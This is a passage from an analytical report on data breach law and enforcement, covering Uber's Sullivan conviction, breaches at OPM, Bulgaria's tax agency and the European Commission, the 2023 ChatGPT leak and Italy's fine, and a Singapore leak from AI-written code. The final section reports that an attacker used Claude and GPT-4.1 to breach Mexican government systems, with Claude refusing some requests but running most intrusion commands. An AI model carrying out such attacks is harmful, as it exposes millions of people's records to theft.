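Sullivan argued that he could not have caused Uber to hide the breach because he had told its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Judge McKeown rejected this in two sentences, saying that it had no support in law and did not account for everything Sullivan had concealed. Telling a chief executive is therefore no defence for someone who misleads a regulator. The ruling does not explain why Kalanick was not charged. The most likely reason is a lack of evidence. Sullivan had testified to the FTC and approved the false statements himself, whereas prosecutors would have had to show that Kalanick also meant to obstruct the inquiry.

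Sullivan is also an imperfect example of a scapegoat. He was a senior executive and a lawyer, unlike the Equifax manager whom Richard Smith blamed for not forwarding an email, and the evidence against him concerned his own decisions.

The other objection is that the conviction will make security staff less open. Sullivan's lawyers wrote in his 2025 request for a rehearing that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cyber incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025). Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed a brief in the appeal. Security chiefs who fear prosecution may put less in writing, leave decisions to lawyers or refuse the job. Companies may also hesitate to run bug bounties if the payments can later be used as evidence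 of a crime.

Sauer and colleagues, writing for the government, rejected the idea that Sullivan was just doing his job. They wrote that his conduct evidently wasn't part of his job, since Uber fired him for it, and was illegal either way. The appeal court thought Sullivan's own theory was the greater danger to bug bounties, because a company that could change the terms of access afterwards could turn an honest researcher into a criminal, and extortionists could demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom.

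The prosecution has the better argument on candour. Sullivan would have avoided both charges by telling the FTC about the breach in November 2016, and Uber escaped prosecution partly because its new management disclosed the breach. The industry's worry is more reasonable for a security chief whose employer wants silence. The conviction gives that person a strong reason to speak up or resign, but no protection against being fired for speaking up.

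### What was not a crime

The FTC's order and the British and French fines dealt with the reused passwords, the exposed key and the unencrypted files. Sullivan was not prosecuted for those failures. Paying the hackers was not an offence in itself, but it was evidence that he meant to hide the theft.

Delay alone would not have been enough either. If the FTC had not been investigating Uber, the obstruction charge would have had no basis. Misprision could still have applied, because the hackers' crime did not depend on the inquiry. But misprision requires a completed felony by someone else, so it is a poor fit when an AI developer is slow to disclose an intrusion by its own agent.

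Sullivan also argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him merely for withholding information that he had no personal duty to disclose. The court did not decide whether that would be a crime, because it held that the jury must have found that he caused Uber to break its own duty to disclose. An employee who knows about a breach but has no part in what the company tells a regulator is in a much safer position than Sullivan was.

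## Public bodies that lost data: the US personnel office, the Bulgarian tax agency, the European Commission

Regulators could take a share of revenue from Uber, Marriott and Facebook. Government offices also lose personal data, often more sensitive data, and the people in their files cannot move to a competitor. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps employment records for the federal government, disclosed that intruders had copied data on about 22 million people. In 2019 someone copied the Bulgarian tax agency's records on more than six million people. In autumn 2026 an AI-assisted attack on the European Commission, the EU's executive, disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days and exposed the names and email addresses of people who used one of its websites.

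### Why governments seldom pay fines

Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each member state decide whether and to what extent its regulator may fine public authorities. The regulator keeps its other powers either way, so it can still reprimand a ministry or order it to change its systems. Countries have made very different choices. The EU's own institutions and American agencies fall under separate laws.

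| Public bodies in | Highest data protection fine |
|---|---|
| Germany and Austria | None, unless the body competes with businesses |
| Ireland | €1 million, unless the body competes with businesses |
| Sweden | 10 million kronor, about €900,000 |
| Bulgaria | €10 million or €20 million, as for companies |
| EU institutions | €50,000 per infringement, €500,000 a year |
| US federal government | None |

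France exempts the state itself from fines, but not other public bodies. In January 2026 the CNIL fined the national employment agency, France Travail, €5 million after attackers accessed the data of tens of millions of jobseekers. British law allows full fines on public bodies, but since 2022 the ICO has fined them only in the worst cases and has heavily reduced those fines. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for mistakenly publishing the names of all its officers and staff, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this policy.

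The usual argument for exempting public bodies from fines is that a fine on a ministry moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another, and the victims are taxpayers too. That is true of the state as a whole but less true of the agency, which has to pay from its own budget. The exemption also leads to odd results when public and private bodies do the same work. A private hospital in Germany can be fined for a leak that a public authority could not be fined for.

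EU institutions are subject to Regulation 2018/1725 instead of the GDPR. It gives them almost the same duties, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces it. Article 66 caps fines for breaking the security and notification duties at €25,000 per infringement and €250,000 a year. The caps for breaking the basic principles are €50,000 and €500,000. Meta's fine over the stolen login tokens was about 500 times the higher annual cap.

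The same article lets the EDPS fine an institution only if it has failed to comply with one of the EDPS's orders, and this condition matters more than the low limits. An institution that loses data through gross carelessness therefore pays no fine the first time, much as a company usually pays the FTC nothing for a first violation. Any fine an institution pays goes into the general EU budget, which also funds the institutions.

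American federal agencies face no comparable fine, and the FTC has no power over them. Agencies must report major security incidents to Congress within seven days, and each large agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who audits its security and can publish the results. Individuals can sue under the Privacy Act of 1974, but they must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that they suffered "actual damages". In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court read those words as covering only financial loss, so a pilot whose HIV status one agency had passed to another could recover nothing for his distress.

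### The US personnel office

Intruders stole two sets of records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). One held the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. The other, far more damaging, came from background investigations of 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for security clearances or other sensitive posts. Clearance applicants list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. The intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which people cannot change. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect.

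In November 2014, months before OPM found the theft, its inspector general reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation and recommended that it consider shutting them down. OPM kept them running. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned on 10 July 2015, the day after the agency announced the 21.5 million figure. Its chief information officer, Donna Seymour, retired the following February, two days before a House committee was due to question her.

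The political response was thus about as fast as the one at Equifax, whose chief executive left less than three weeks after the company announced its breach. Compensation came much later. A federal judge dismissed the victims' claims in 2017, but an appeals court revived them in 2019, holding that the victims had standing and that OPM's failure to act on repeated warnings could plausibly count as wilful. The inspector general's reports helped these claimants in the same way that the 2012 FTC order helped Facebook's shareholders, by proving that the people in charge already knew about the problems.

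A court approved a $63 million settlement of the case in October 2022. The government paid $60 million, and a contractor that had carried out background checks paid $3 million. The total was less than $3 for each of the 22 million people affected, but only those who had lost money could claim, and each valid claim was worth between $700 and $10,000. Most had no such loss, because a foreign intelligence service has little reason to open credit cards in its targets' names. Congress separately paid for identity protection for all 22 million, due to last until September 2026.

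### The Bulgarian tax agency and the fear of misuse

In July 2019 an anonymous sender emailed Bulgarian journalists, offering data from the National Revenue Agency. The files covered more than six million people, about two million of whom had died, in a country of seven million. Police arrested a 20-year-old employee of a security company. The finance minister apologised in parliament but stayed in office.

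Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the tax agency 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million, at the end of August. The agency said it would appeal. The authority took about six weeks, compared with the ICO's 23 months over Marriott. It did not have to consult foreign regulators or deal with a company headquartered abroad, two of the usual reasons for delay.

Hundreds of Bulgarians then sued for compensation. One, known in the case as VB, asked for 1,000 leva, about €510. VB had lost no money but feared that someone might use the data for blackmail, assault or kidnapping. A Sofia court rejected the claim, partly because outsiders had committed the theft and VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to read the GDPR. The Court of Justice answered on 14 December 2023, in case C-340/21:

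- A successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate.
- In court, the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. The victim does not have to prove that it was not.
- The controller cannot escape paying just because outsiders caused the harm.
- Fear that someone may misuse the data can in itself count as damage, if the national court finds the fear well founded.

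The burden of proof matters most here because victims of a breach almost never know how an organisation configured its servers, so requiring them to prove fault would defeat most claims. The court also held that an expert's report is not automatically decisive, so judges have to examine the security measures themselves. An organisation that kept no record of its risk assessments will find it hard to win such a case, even if its security was reasonable.

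The ruling on fear goes further than American law. VB's claim could not have succeeded against a US agency after *Cooper*, and under *TransUnion* a risk of future harm does not support damages in a federal court. The Court of Justice has since limited the ruling, holding in a 2024 case that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation. In that case, an electronics shop had handed a customer's papers to a stranger, who returned them unread within half an hour.

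Compensation per person is small, but the total can far exceed a fine. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court, in a case about the scraped Facebook profiles, suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation for simply losing control of one's data. At that rate, the four million living Bulgarians in the files could claim €400 million in total, about 150 times the fine. Few people will go to court over €100, and unlike an American class action, a claim of this kind does not automatically include everyone affected. But damages may be the only financial risk for a public body that its country has exempted from fines.

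### The Commission's two earlier breaches in 2026

The Commission had disclosed two incidents in 2026 before the AI-assisted attack. On 30 January it detected an intrusion into the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. According to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026), the intrusion may have exposed some staff contact details, but the Commission said it had contained the incident within nine hours and found no compromised devices.

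The second was much larger. On 24 March the Commission's security team received alerts from the cloud account behind europa.eu, the EU's family of public websites. The intruder had held a key to the account since 19 March, and the Commission cut off access on 25 March. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, later published a report on the breach with the Commission's agreement. The intruder had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data belonging to up to 71 clients of the web hosting service, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission. The data included names, usernames, email addresses and almost 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of those files were automatic notices, but some may contain messages that members of the public had sent in. A criminal group published all the stolen data on 28 March.

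CERT-EU traced the theft to a security tool that other attackers had tampered with and that the Commission had received through normal software updates. An organisation breached this way has a better defence than Equifax had, because it was keeping its software up to date. The Commission also reported the breach quickly. It told CERT-EU within a day, as EU law requires, informed the EDPS, and announced the breach publicly three days after the first alerts.

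### The attack of October 2026

The Commission detected the first signs of another attack on 22 October 2026 but did not announce it. Early in November it called an urgent meeting of its Corporate Management Board, the top body for internal management, according to Lazzaroni's *Cyberattaque à la Commission européenne* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Meanwhile, staff could not use Sysper, the personnel platform for payslips, working hours and leave requests, or MyPMO, which handles claims for medical expenses. Translation services also had problems. The Commission had switched off several applications as a precaution but continued to pay salaries normally.

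The disruption lasted more than ten days. Sysper and MyPMO came back at the start of the week of 16 November, but Sysper failed again on 18 November. That day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, briefed the other commissioners.

Politico broke the story on 19 November, and the Commission confirmed the attack the same day, four weeks after detecting it. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). He said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. Asked why the Commission had not spoken earlier, he said there was "no hiding whatsoever" and that publicising defensive measures could undermine them.

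Regnier had spoken only about staff, and only about a breach affecting them "broadly", but some coverage turned this into a broader assurance. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) summarised the position on 20 November as no evidence of a data breach. Yet the Commission also said it had already notified the people affected, which is hard to explain if it thought nobody's data was at risk.

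On 23 November the Commission announced that data had leaked after all, from EU Academy, a website that offers courses on EU policy to people outside the institutions. The data included names and email addresses, but Regnier did not say how many people were affected, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The Commission took the site offline. Regnier declined to say whether the wider attack was under control.

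The two statements are consistent, because the first was about staff and the second about outside users. Still, anyone who read the headlines on 20 November would have thought that no personal data had leaked. Equifax Ltd's notice of September 2017 also gave a false impression, but Equifax Ltd already believed that the true number was far higher. Nothing public shows that the Commission knew of the EU Academy leak on 19 November.

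The assessment of how sensitive the data is may still change. Names and email addresses are useful mainly for sending convincing fraudulent messages. Medical claims would be far more serious, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers read or copied any, and an application can go offline without its data being stolen. In mid-November an EU official told Politico that the Commission thought it had contained most of the attack but did not know the extent of the damage.

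### What is known about the AI tool

The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an openly available program that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems with the help of commercial AI models. Its stated purpose is to help organisations test their own security. It came out in July 2026, about three months before the Commission detected the attack. By mid-November the FBI was warning that criminals and state-backed groups were using it against government agencies and dozens of important industries, and that some intruders had obtained high-level access in under three hours.

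The attackers likely used ARTEX against the Commission, but this has not been officially confirmed. In early November CERT-EU called it "highly likely" that someone had used ARTEX against the bodies CERT-EU protects, but did not name any of them. Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified the use of ARTEX against the Commission. Regnier confirmed only that the attackers had used an AI tool. Lazzaroni points out that even if ARTEX was part of the campaign, no public evidence shows that it compromised the personnel systems.

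According to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Deccan Chronicle, this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack using an AI tool. The label "AI-generated" is slightly misleading because, although ARTEX automates much of the work, a person has to direct it at a target. On the available evidence, this was an AI-assisted attack with a human culprit. The Commission has not identified the culprit and says it will not do so before its investigation ends, and nobody can be indicted or sanctioned without being identified.

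It is also unclear which company's model the attackers used. That matters because the developer of a commercial model can close accounts and keep records of customers' requests, while the publisher of a free program has no customers to monitor. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that the important point was the spread of tools like ARTEX, rather than ARTEX itself, because such tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and with less skill.

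The Commission had reason to expect this kind of attack. CERT-EU had warned in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that models anyone can download were catching up with the best commercial ones, which would let more attackers find software flaws. It added that flaws in internet-facing software had been the most damaging way into EU bodies for two years running. The legal test refers to the state of the art, so a warning like this makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The warning does not show that the Commission ignored the advice, and CERT-EU had begun using AI to test the institutions' defences.

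### What staff and users were told

The strongest public criticism came from the Commission's own employees. Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026) reported on 20 November that the main civil servants' union had criticised senior managers for letting staff learn of the breach from the press. Cristiano Sebastiani, president of the union Renouveau & Démocratie, wrote to staff that the Commission had not sent any message about the attack to all employees, which he called unacceptable.

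According to Sabah's *AB Komisyonu'nda siber saldırı skandalı büyüyor* (2026), Sebastiani, the union leader, also made the more serious accusation that managers had told some staff there had been no cyberattack, only a routine technical fault. The need to keep defensive measures secret can justify withholding details but not making false statements. The managers may not have known the truth, since the Commission had told so few people. Sebastiani asked for an independent review and an immediate statement of which data the attackers had reached. The Commission had not answered the criticism by 21 November.

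Two days later, Virkkunen and the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, sent staff a note warning of further temporary outages while the Commission strengthened its systems. They argued that institutions cannot counter attackers who work at machine speed with defences that work at human speed.

EU Academy users got a notice on the website but no individual email, according to the Greek journalist Παναγιωτοπούλου (2026) in *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν*. The notice told them to watch for suspicious messages and not to share personal information with anyone who contacted them about the site. As under the GDPR, the Commission has to tell people only about a breach likely to put them at high risk, and a leak of names and email addresses alone may not meet that test. If the breach does meet it, a public notice is enough only when contacting people directly would take disproportionate effort.

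The Commission would struggle to show that contacting users directly would take disproportionate effort, because the data included their email addresses. Someone who took a course two years ago has little reason to visit a website that is offline. In the Marriott case, the ICO thought that a website and a press release alone would not have been enough. The best argument for the Commission's choice is that it tells people in the notice to distrust unexpected emails about EU Academy, and a direct notification would have been such an email.

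### Does the Commission face equal scrutiny?

The Commission, which enforces the AI Act against the developers of the most powerful models, has much the same duties as a company when it loses personal data, but it faces much smaller fines. A company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €40 million for inadequate security under Article 32 of the GDPR. The Commission could be fined only if it first disobeyed the EDPS, and then by up to €25,000. The AI Act also sets lower limits for EU institutions, which can be fined up to €1.5 million for using a banned AI system, compared with €35 million or 7% of turnover for companies.

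The supervisor's independence is also open to question, though less so. The European Parliament and the member states jointly appoint the head of the EDPS, but from a list that the Commission draws up. The EDPS has still been willing to confront the Commission. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection rules and ordered it to stop some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its arrangements, and the EDPS closed the case in July 2025. An order from the EDPS can therefore change what the Commission does, even without a fine.

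The EDPS confirmed that the Commission had informed it about the October attack, but the timing will be a question for any investigation. If the Commission knew on 22 October that the attack involved personal data, its 72-hour reporting deadline was 25 October. If it learned of the EU Academy leak only shortly before 23 November, it may have reported in time. The ICO accepted the same argument from Marriott. If the EDPS rejected it, EU institutions would face a stricter rule than the ICO applied to Marriott.

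Victims can also claim compensation, as VB did in Bulgaria. Regulation 2018/1725 gives them that right against EU institutions. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay a German man €400 because one of its websites had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States. If judges apply the reasoning of C-340/21 to the institutions, the Commission would have to prove that its security was appropriate, and an EU Academy user with a well-founded fear that their data will be misused could win a similar sum without proving financial loss. If 1,250 claimants each won €400, the total would equal the highest annual fine.

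Political control is formally stronger. The European Parliament can question commissioners in public, refuse to approve the Commission's accounts and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority. But it cannot dismiss a single commissioner, and dismissing all of them is far too drastic a response to a data leak. The president of the United States could accept the resignation of OPM's director and leave the rest of the government in place. The Commission's president can also require one commissioner to resign, but that leaves the decision with the institution that lost the data.

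The Commission also has an interest in how strict the rules are. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal, a company that leaked only names and email addresses might decide that the risk was not high and never tell a regulator. That may be a sensible way to cut paperwork, but it would affect cases like the EU Academy leak, and the Commission would be more persuasive about it if it published a full account of its own breach. It published such an account of the March theft through CERT-EU, once the attack was over. A similar account of the October attack, and a published EDPS decision on the security measures and the timing of the notices, would put the Commission under roughly the scrutiny Marriott faced in Britain, apart from the fine.

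## Leaks without an attacker: ChatGPT in 2023 and AI-written code in Singapore

Unlike the attack on the European Commission, whose culprit nobody has named, many leaks involve no attacker. In March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, showed some customers other people's details. In April 2026 a Singapore food company exposed more than 95,000 email addresses through a program that an employee had written with an AI tool. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million after an investigation that began with the ChatGPT leak, but a Rome court annulled the fine. Singapore accepted a formal promise from the food company to improve its practices and imposed no fine.

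### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline that day. Four days later, in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, it disclosed that the same fault might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. A stranger could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page during those hours. OpenAI therefore believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else.

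The fault was in the software around the chatbot, not in the language model. ChatGPT's servers used a pool of shared connections to reach a fast temporary store of user information. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could pick it up. Usually this caused an error message, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the system displayed it as if it belonged to the new user. The bug was in an open-source software library, but it did serious damage only after OpenAI changed its own server at 1 a.m. Pacific time and cancellations rose sharply.

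OpenAI learned of the problem from a user at 7:50 that morning, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), the full decision of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. OpenAI emailed everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy. On 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, it also reported the breach to the Irish DPC, with a breakdown of affected users by country. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the breach from the press.

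### Italy's ban and the conditions for ending it

On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The leak had prompted the investigation, but the order rested on wider objections. The Garante thought OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, produced false statements about real people and did nothing to check users' ages.

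OpenAI met the regulator on 5 April and offered to cooperate over the next two days, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records. The Garante then agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. By 30 April OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data
- show users a link to that notice before they registered
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
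- let users object to training on their conversations
- let other people object to the use of data about them
- let people have false information about them corrected or deleted
- ask every user in Italy to declare their age

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a proper age verification system by the end of May. It reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

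None of the nine conditions dealt with the leak. OpenAI had already fixed the bug and added checks that each reply belonged to the person asking. The ban was still the most effective measure any regulator took after the leak, because within a month OpenAI changed how it treated users. Before the Garante intervened, people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI told the regulator in 2024 that the changes had become permanent.

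For the information campaign, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, one of which also interviewed its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante first, but it had not done so. The Garante objected strongly and later treated this failure as a separate infringement.

### The breach notice and the €15 million fine

The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and adopted its decision that November. It announced the decision on 20 December 2024 (Garante Privacy, 2024), 21 months after the leak. OpenAI had to pay €15 million and run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The fine was the first over generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Only one of the decision's five main findings concerned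 the leak.

| Finding | GDPR articles |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not report the leak to the Garante | 33 |
| It could not show that it had a legal basis for training its models before it launched ChatGPT | 5(2), 6 |
| It did not properly inform users and other people about the use of their data | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 |
| It had no system for checking users' ages | 24, 25(1) |
| It did not carry out the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) |

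The finding on training data concerned timing and paperwork. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but finished the first draft of its legal assessment only on 24 February 2023. The Garante did not decide whether a developer may train a model on personal data without consent, because it considered that Ireland's question to decide. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13 and required parental permission for teenagers, but anyone could sign up without giving their age.

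OpenAI had told a regulator about the breach in time, but the Garante held that it had told the wrong one. Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU on 20 March 2023, it had no lead authority and had to notify the authority of every member state with affected users. OpenAI argued that it was about to open an Irish subsidiary, which it founded on 24 March, and had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the information on. The Garante replied that an establishment has to be a real and lasting operation, and that the Irish company did not exist on the day of the leak.

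The Garante was right about the rule, but this omission did little harm because OpenAI had contacted the 440 Italians directly and published an explanation. If the same leak happened today, reporting it only to the Irish regulator would satisfy the GDPR. The Garante did not charge OpenAI with inadequate security, although the leak was by definition a security failure.

South Korea reached a similar result much faster and with a much smaller fine. In July 2023 its Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for being late to report the exposure of 687 South Korean users' data. Korean law then required online services to report a leak within 24 hours. The commission did not find that OpenAI had neglected normally expected security precautions.

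### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the Italian decision in court. In March 2025 a Rome judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the same court annulled the whole decision, including the information campaign (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026)).

The judge, Damiana Colla, needed only the first of OpenAI's ten reasons for annulment, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had existed since March 2023, but the Irish DPC recognised it as the company's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, when the subsidiary took over the service for European users. Ireland became the lead authority that day, 20 days after the Garante had charged OpenAI. The judge held that the Garante had been entitled to open the case but should then have transferred it to Ireland.

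The GDPR has no rule for what happens when a company acquires a main establishment during an investigation. The court relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case should go to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only infringements that were still going on. In its view, OpenAI's failure to report the leak was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out, so Italy kept the power to punish it. The Garante had sent Ireland only the parts of the case that it regarded as continuing.

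The judge rejected this distinction for several reasons. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, which implies that it can also arise with completed ones. It is also often unclear whether an infringement has ended, and a court would have to examine the merits before it could tell which regulator was allowed to act. Several regulators could end up with pieces of the same case, as had happened here, where regulators in other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

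The written reasons for the ruling, released in May, show that the judge did not consider the substance of the Garante's decision, so the ruling does not clear OpenAI, and whether it should have notified the Garante is still an open legal question. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in June that the judge had not considered the substance, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, had described it as overturning the substance of the decision. The judge made each side pay its own costs, partly because the issue was new. The ruling can now be challenged only before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court.

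The judge's reading provides certainty, since a company and its regulators can tell from a date who is in charge. But it also lets a foreign developer facing charges in one country move the case to another by opening an office there before the decision. The new lead authority can use the evidence already collected, and the first regulator can still object to the new authority's draft decision. However, the case starts again with a different regulator, and the Irish DPC took more than five years to decide each of the two most recent Facebook breach cases.

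The judge noted that urgent provisional measures do not have to come from the lead authority, so national regulators still have a faster option. They could impose a temporary ban like Italy's in 2023 on a developer with an Irish office, but only for up to three months.

### Singapore's first AI-related breach

In April 2026, Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore company best known for its barbecued pork, used an AI tool for its business for the first time. An employee asked the tool to write a program that would send a marketing email to customers in batches. The program put 1,000 addresses at a time into the same message, so each recipient could see up to 999 others. The emails went out on 25 April. The error affected more than 95,000 customers, according to *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026), a Straits Times report that draws on the published account of the Personal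 Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection authority, and its answers to the newspaper. The company stopped the mailing when it discovered the error and told all the customers. The PDPC received notice on 27 April.

The PDPC held Bee Cheng Hiang responsible and attributed the breach to human error. In its view, the tool had not malfunctioned, because the employee had never asked for a program that hid the addresses. Moving a couple of brackets would have corrected the program. The PDPC's main criticism was that the company had not tested the program properly. The employee sent a test email but checked only the activity log, not the message itself, where the addresses would have been visible. Nobody else reviewed the work, and the company had no policy on using generative AI.

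The PDPC was enforcing a law about personal data. The AI tool wrote the code and never handled the customer list, so its developer had no data protection duties towards the customers. It is debatable whether the tool deserved to be cleared so completely, because a competent programmer given the same request would probably have hidden the addresses without being told to. That is a criticism of the tool's quality, though, and even if the tool had been clearly defective, the company would still have had to check what it was about to send.

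### The sanction

On 2 September 2026 the PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking from Bee Cheng Hiang, a formal promise to fix its problems. The regulator could have sought a fine of up to S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. PDPC's *Undertakings* explains that the regulator may accept such a promise from an organisation that has "potentially contravened" the law. The PDPC therefore made no formal finding that Bee Cheng Hiang broke the law, which limits the case's value as a precedent.

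The company promised to get an independent technical review of any AI-generated code that involves personal data, and to run tests that send emails to dummy accounts first. It will also install software that blocks mass emails with several addresses in one field, write a procedure for handling breaches and train its staff. At least two employees already check every bulk email before it goes out.

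A case from the same year suggests that the lack of a fine had little to do with AI. In January 2026 the PDPC fined People Central, a supplier of personnel software, S$17,500 after an attacker deleted its databases and probably copied the data of 95,000 people, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore PDPC fines several organizations* (2026) reports. The two leaks affected almost the same number of people, but People Central's data had probably gone on sale to criminals, whereas Bee Cheng Hiang exposed only email addresses and the PDPC found no sign of misuse. The fine was modest, which suggests a company in Singapore risks little money for a first leak of this size.

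### Why AI was no excuse

The PDPC expected more of Bee Cheng Hiang because the company had used AI. It faulted the company for having no rules on AI tools and advised other organisations to assess the risks to personal data before adopting them. A company that had hired a freelance programmer to write the same email program would have faced the same criticism about testing, but not about AI policy. The PDPC had published guidelines on generative AI on 20 July, between the leak and the undertaking, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026).

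OpenAI also relied on code it had not written, and it told the Garante that the bug in the open-source library was previously unknown. That is a better explanation than Bee Cheng Hiang's, because the ChatGPT fault appeared only when cancelled requests coincided with other users' traffic, while anyone who opened the test email in Singapore would have seen the mistake. It may help explain why neither Italy nor South Korea punished OpenAI for poor security. But OpenAI still had to report the leak on time to each regulator entitled to know, since that duty applies whoever wrote the faulty code.

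## Criminals using commercial AI models: Mexico and Spain

In Mexico, an unidentified attacker used two American AI models to break into government systems. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that the attacker entered the systems of nine public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole data that included about 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico's tax authority says it has found no sign of a breach, and nobody is publicly known to have been penalized. In September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced the first breach reported to it in which an AI agent had carried out the attack. On present evidence, both attacks were AI-assisted.

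### Gambit's evidence

Gambit was searching the internet for traces of recent attacks when it found records the attacker had left open to the public. The records included long conversations with Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Gambit published a first account in late February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April.

The attacker sent Claude more than 1,000 written requests, which led to more than 5,000 commands on the agencies' computers, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly to analyze the stolen data, and it produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers. Claude refused some requests and questioned whether the work was legitimate, but it carried out many others.

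Besides the tax records, Gambit listed 15.5 million vehicle registrations with names and addresses, details of 3.6 million property owners, voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details. Thomson Reuters adds that the attacker used Claude to look for the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signature, which people use to sign tax returns and official paperwork. Anyone with those keys could sign documents in someone else's name, but it is not clear that the attacker obtained any.

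Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million tax records must include companies, people who have died or duplicates. Gambit put the total stolen data at 150 gigabytes, which is less than 800 bytes per tax record even if it was all tax data. Unless the files were heavily compressed, that is enough for a name, a tax number and an address, but not for everyone's full tax history. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that the attacker also built a tool to query government data in real time, so some of the 195 million may be records the attacker could look up but did not copy.

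Accounts differ on other details. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* gives Gambit's early count of ten agencies and a financial institution, while the later report lists nine public bodies. Most accounts describe one person, but Live Science describes a small group. Gambit has not named anyone, and its researchers do not believe a foreign government was involved.

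Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention. It had announced its existence and $61 million in funding only the week before, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Still, the two AI developers confirmed part of its report by banning the accounts involved. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an anonymous online summary, says that the industrial security company Dragos separately investigated the intrusion at a water utility and found an attempt to reach the systems that run the utility's equipment.

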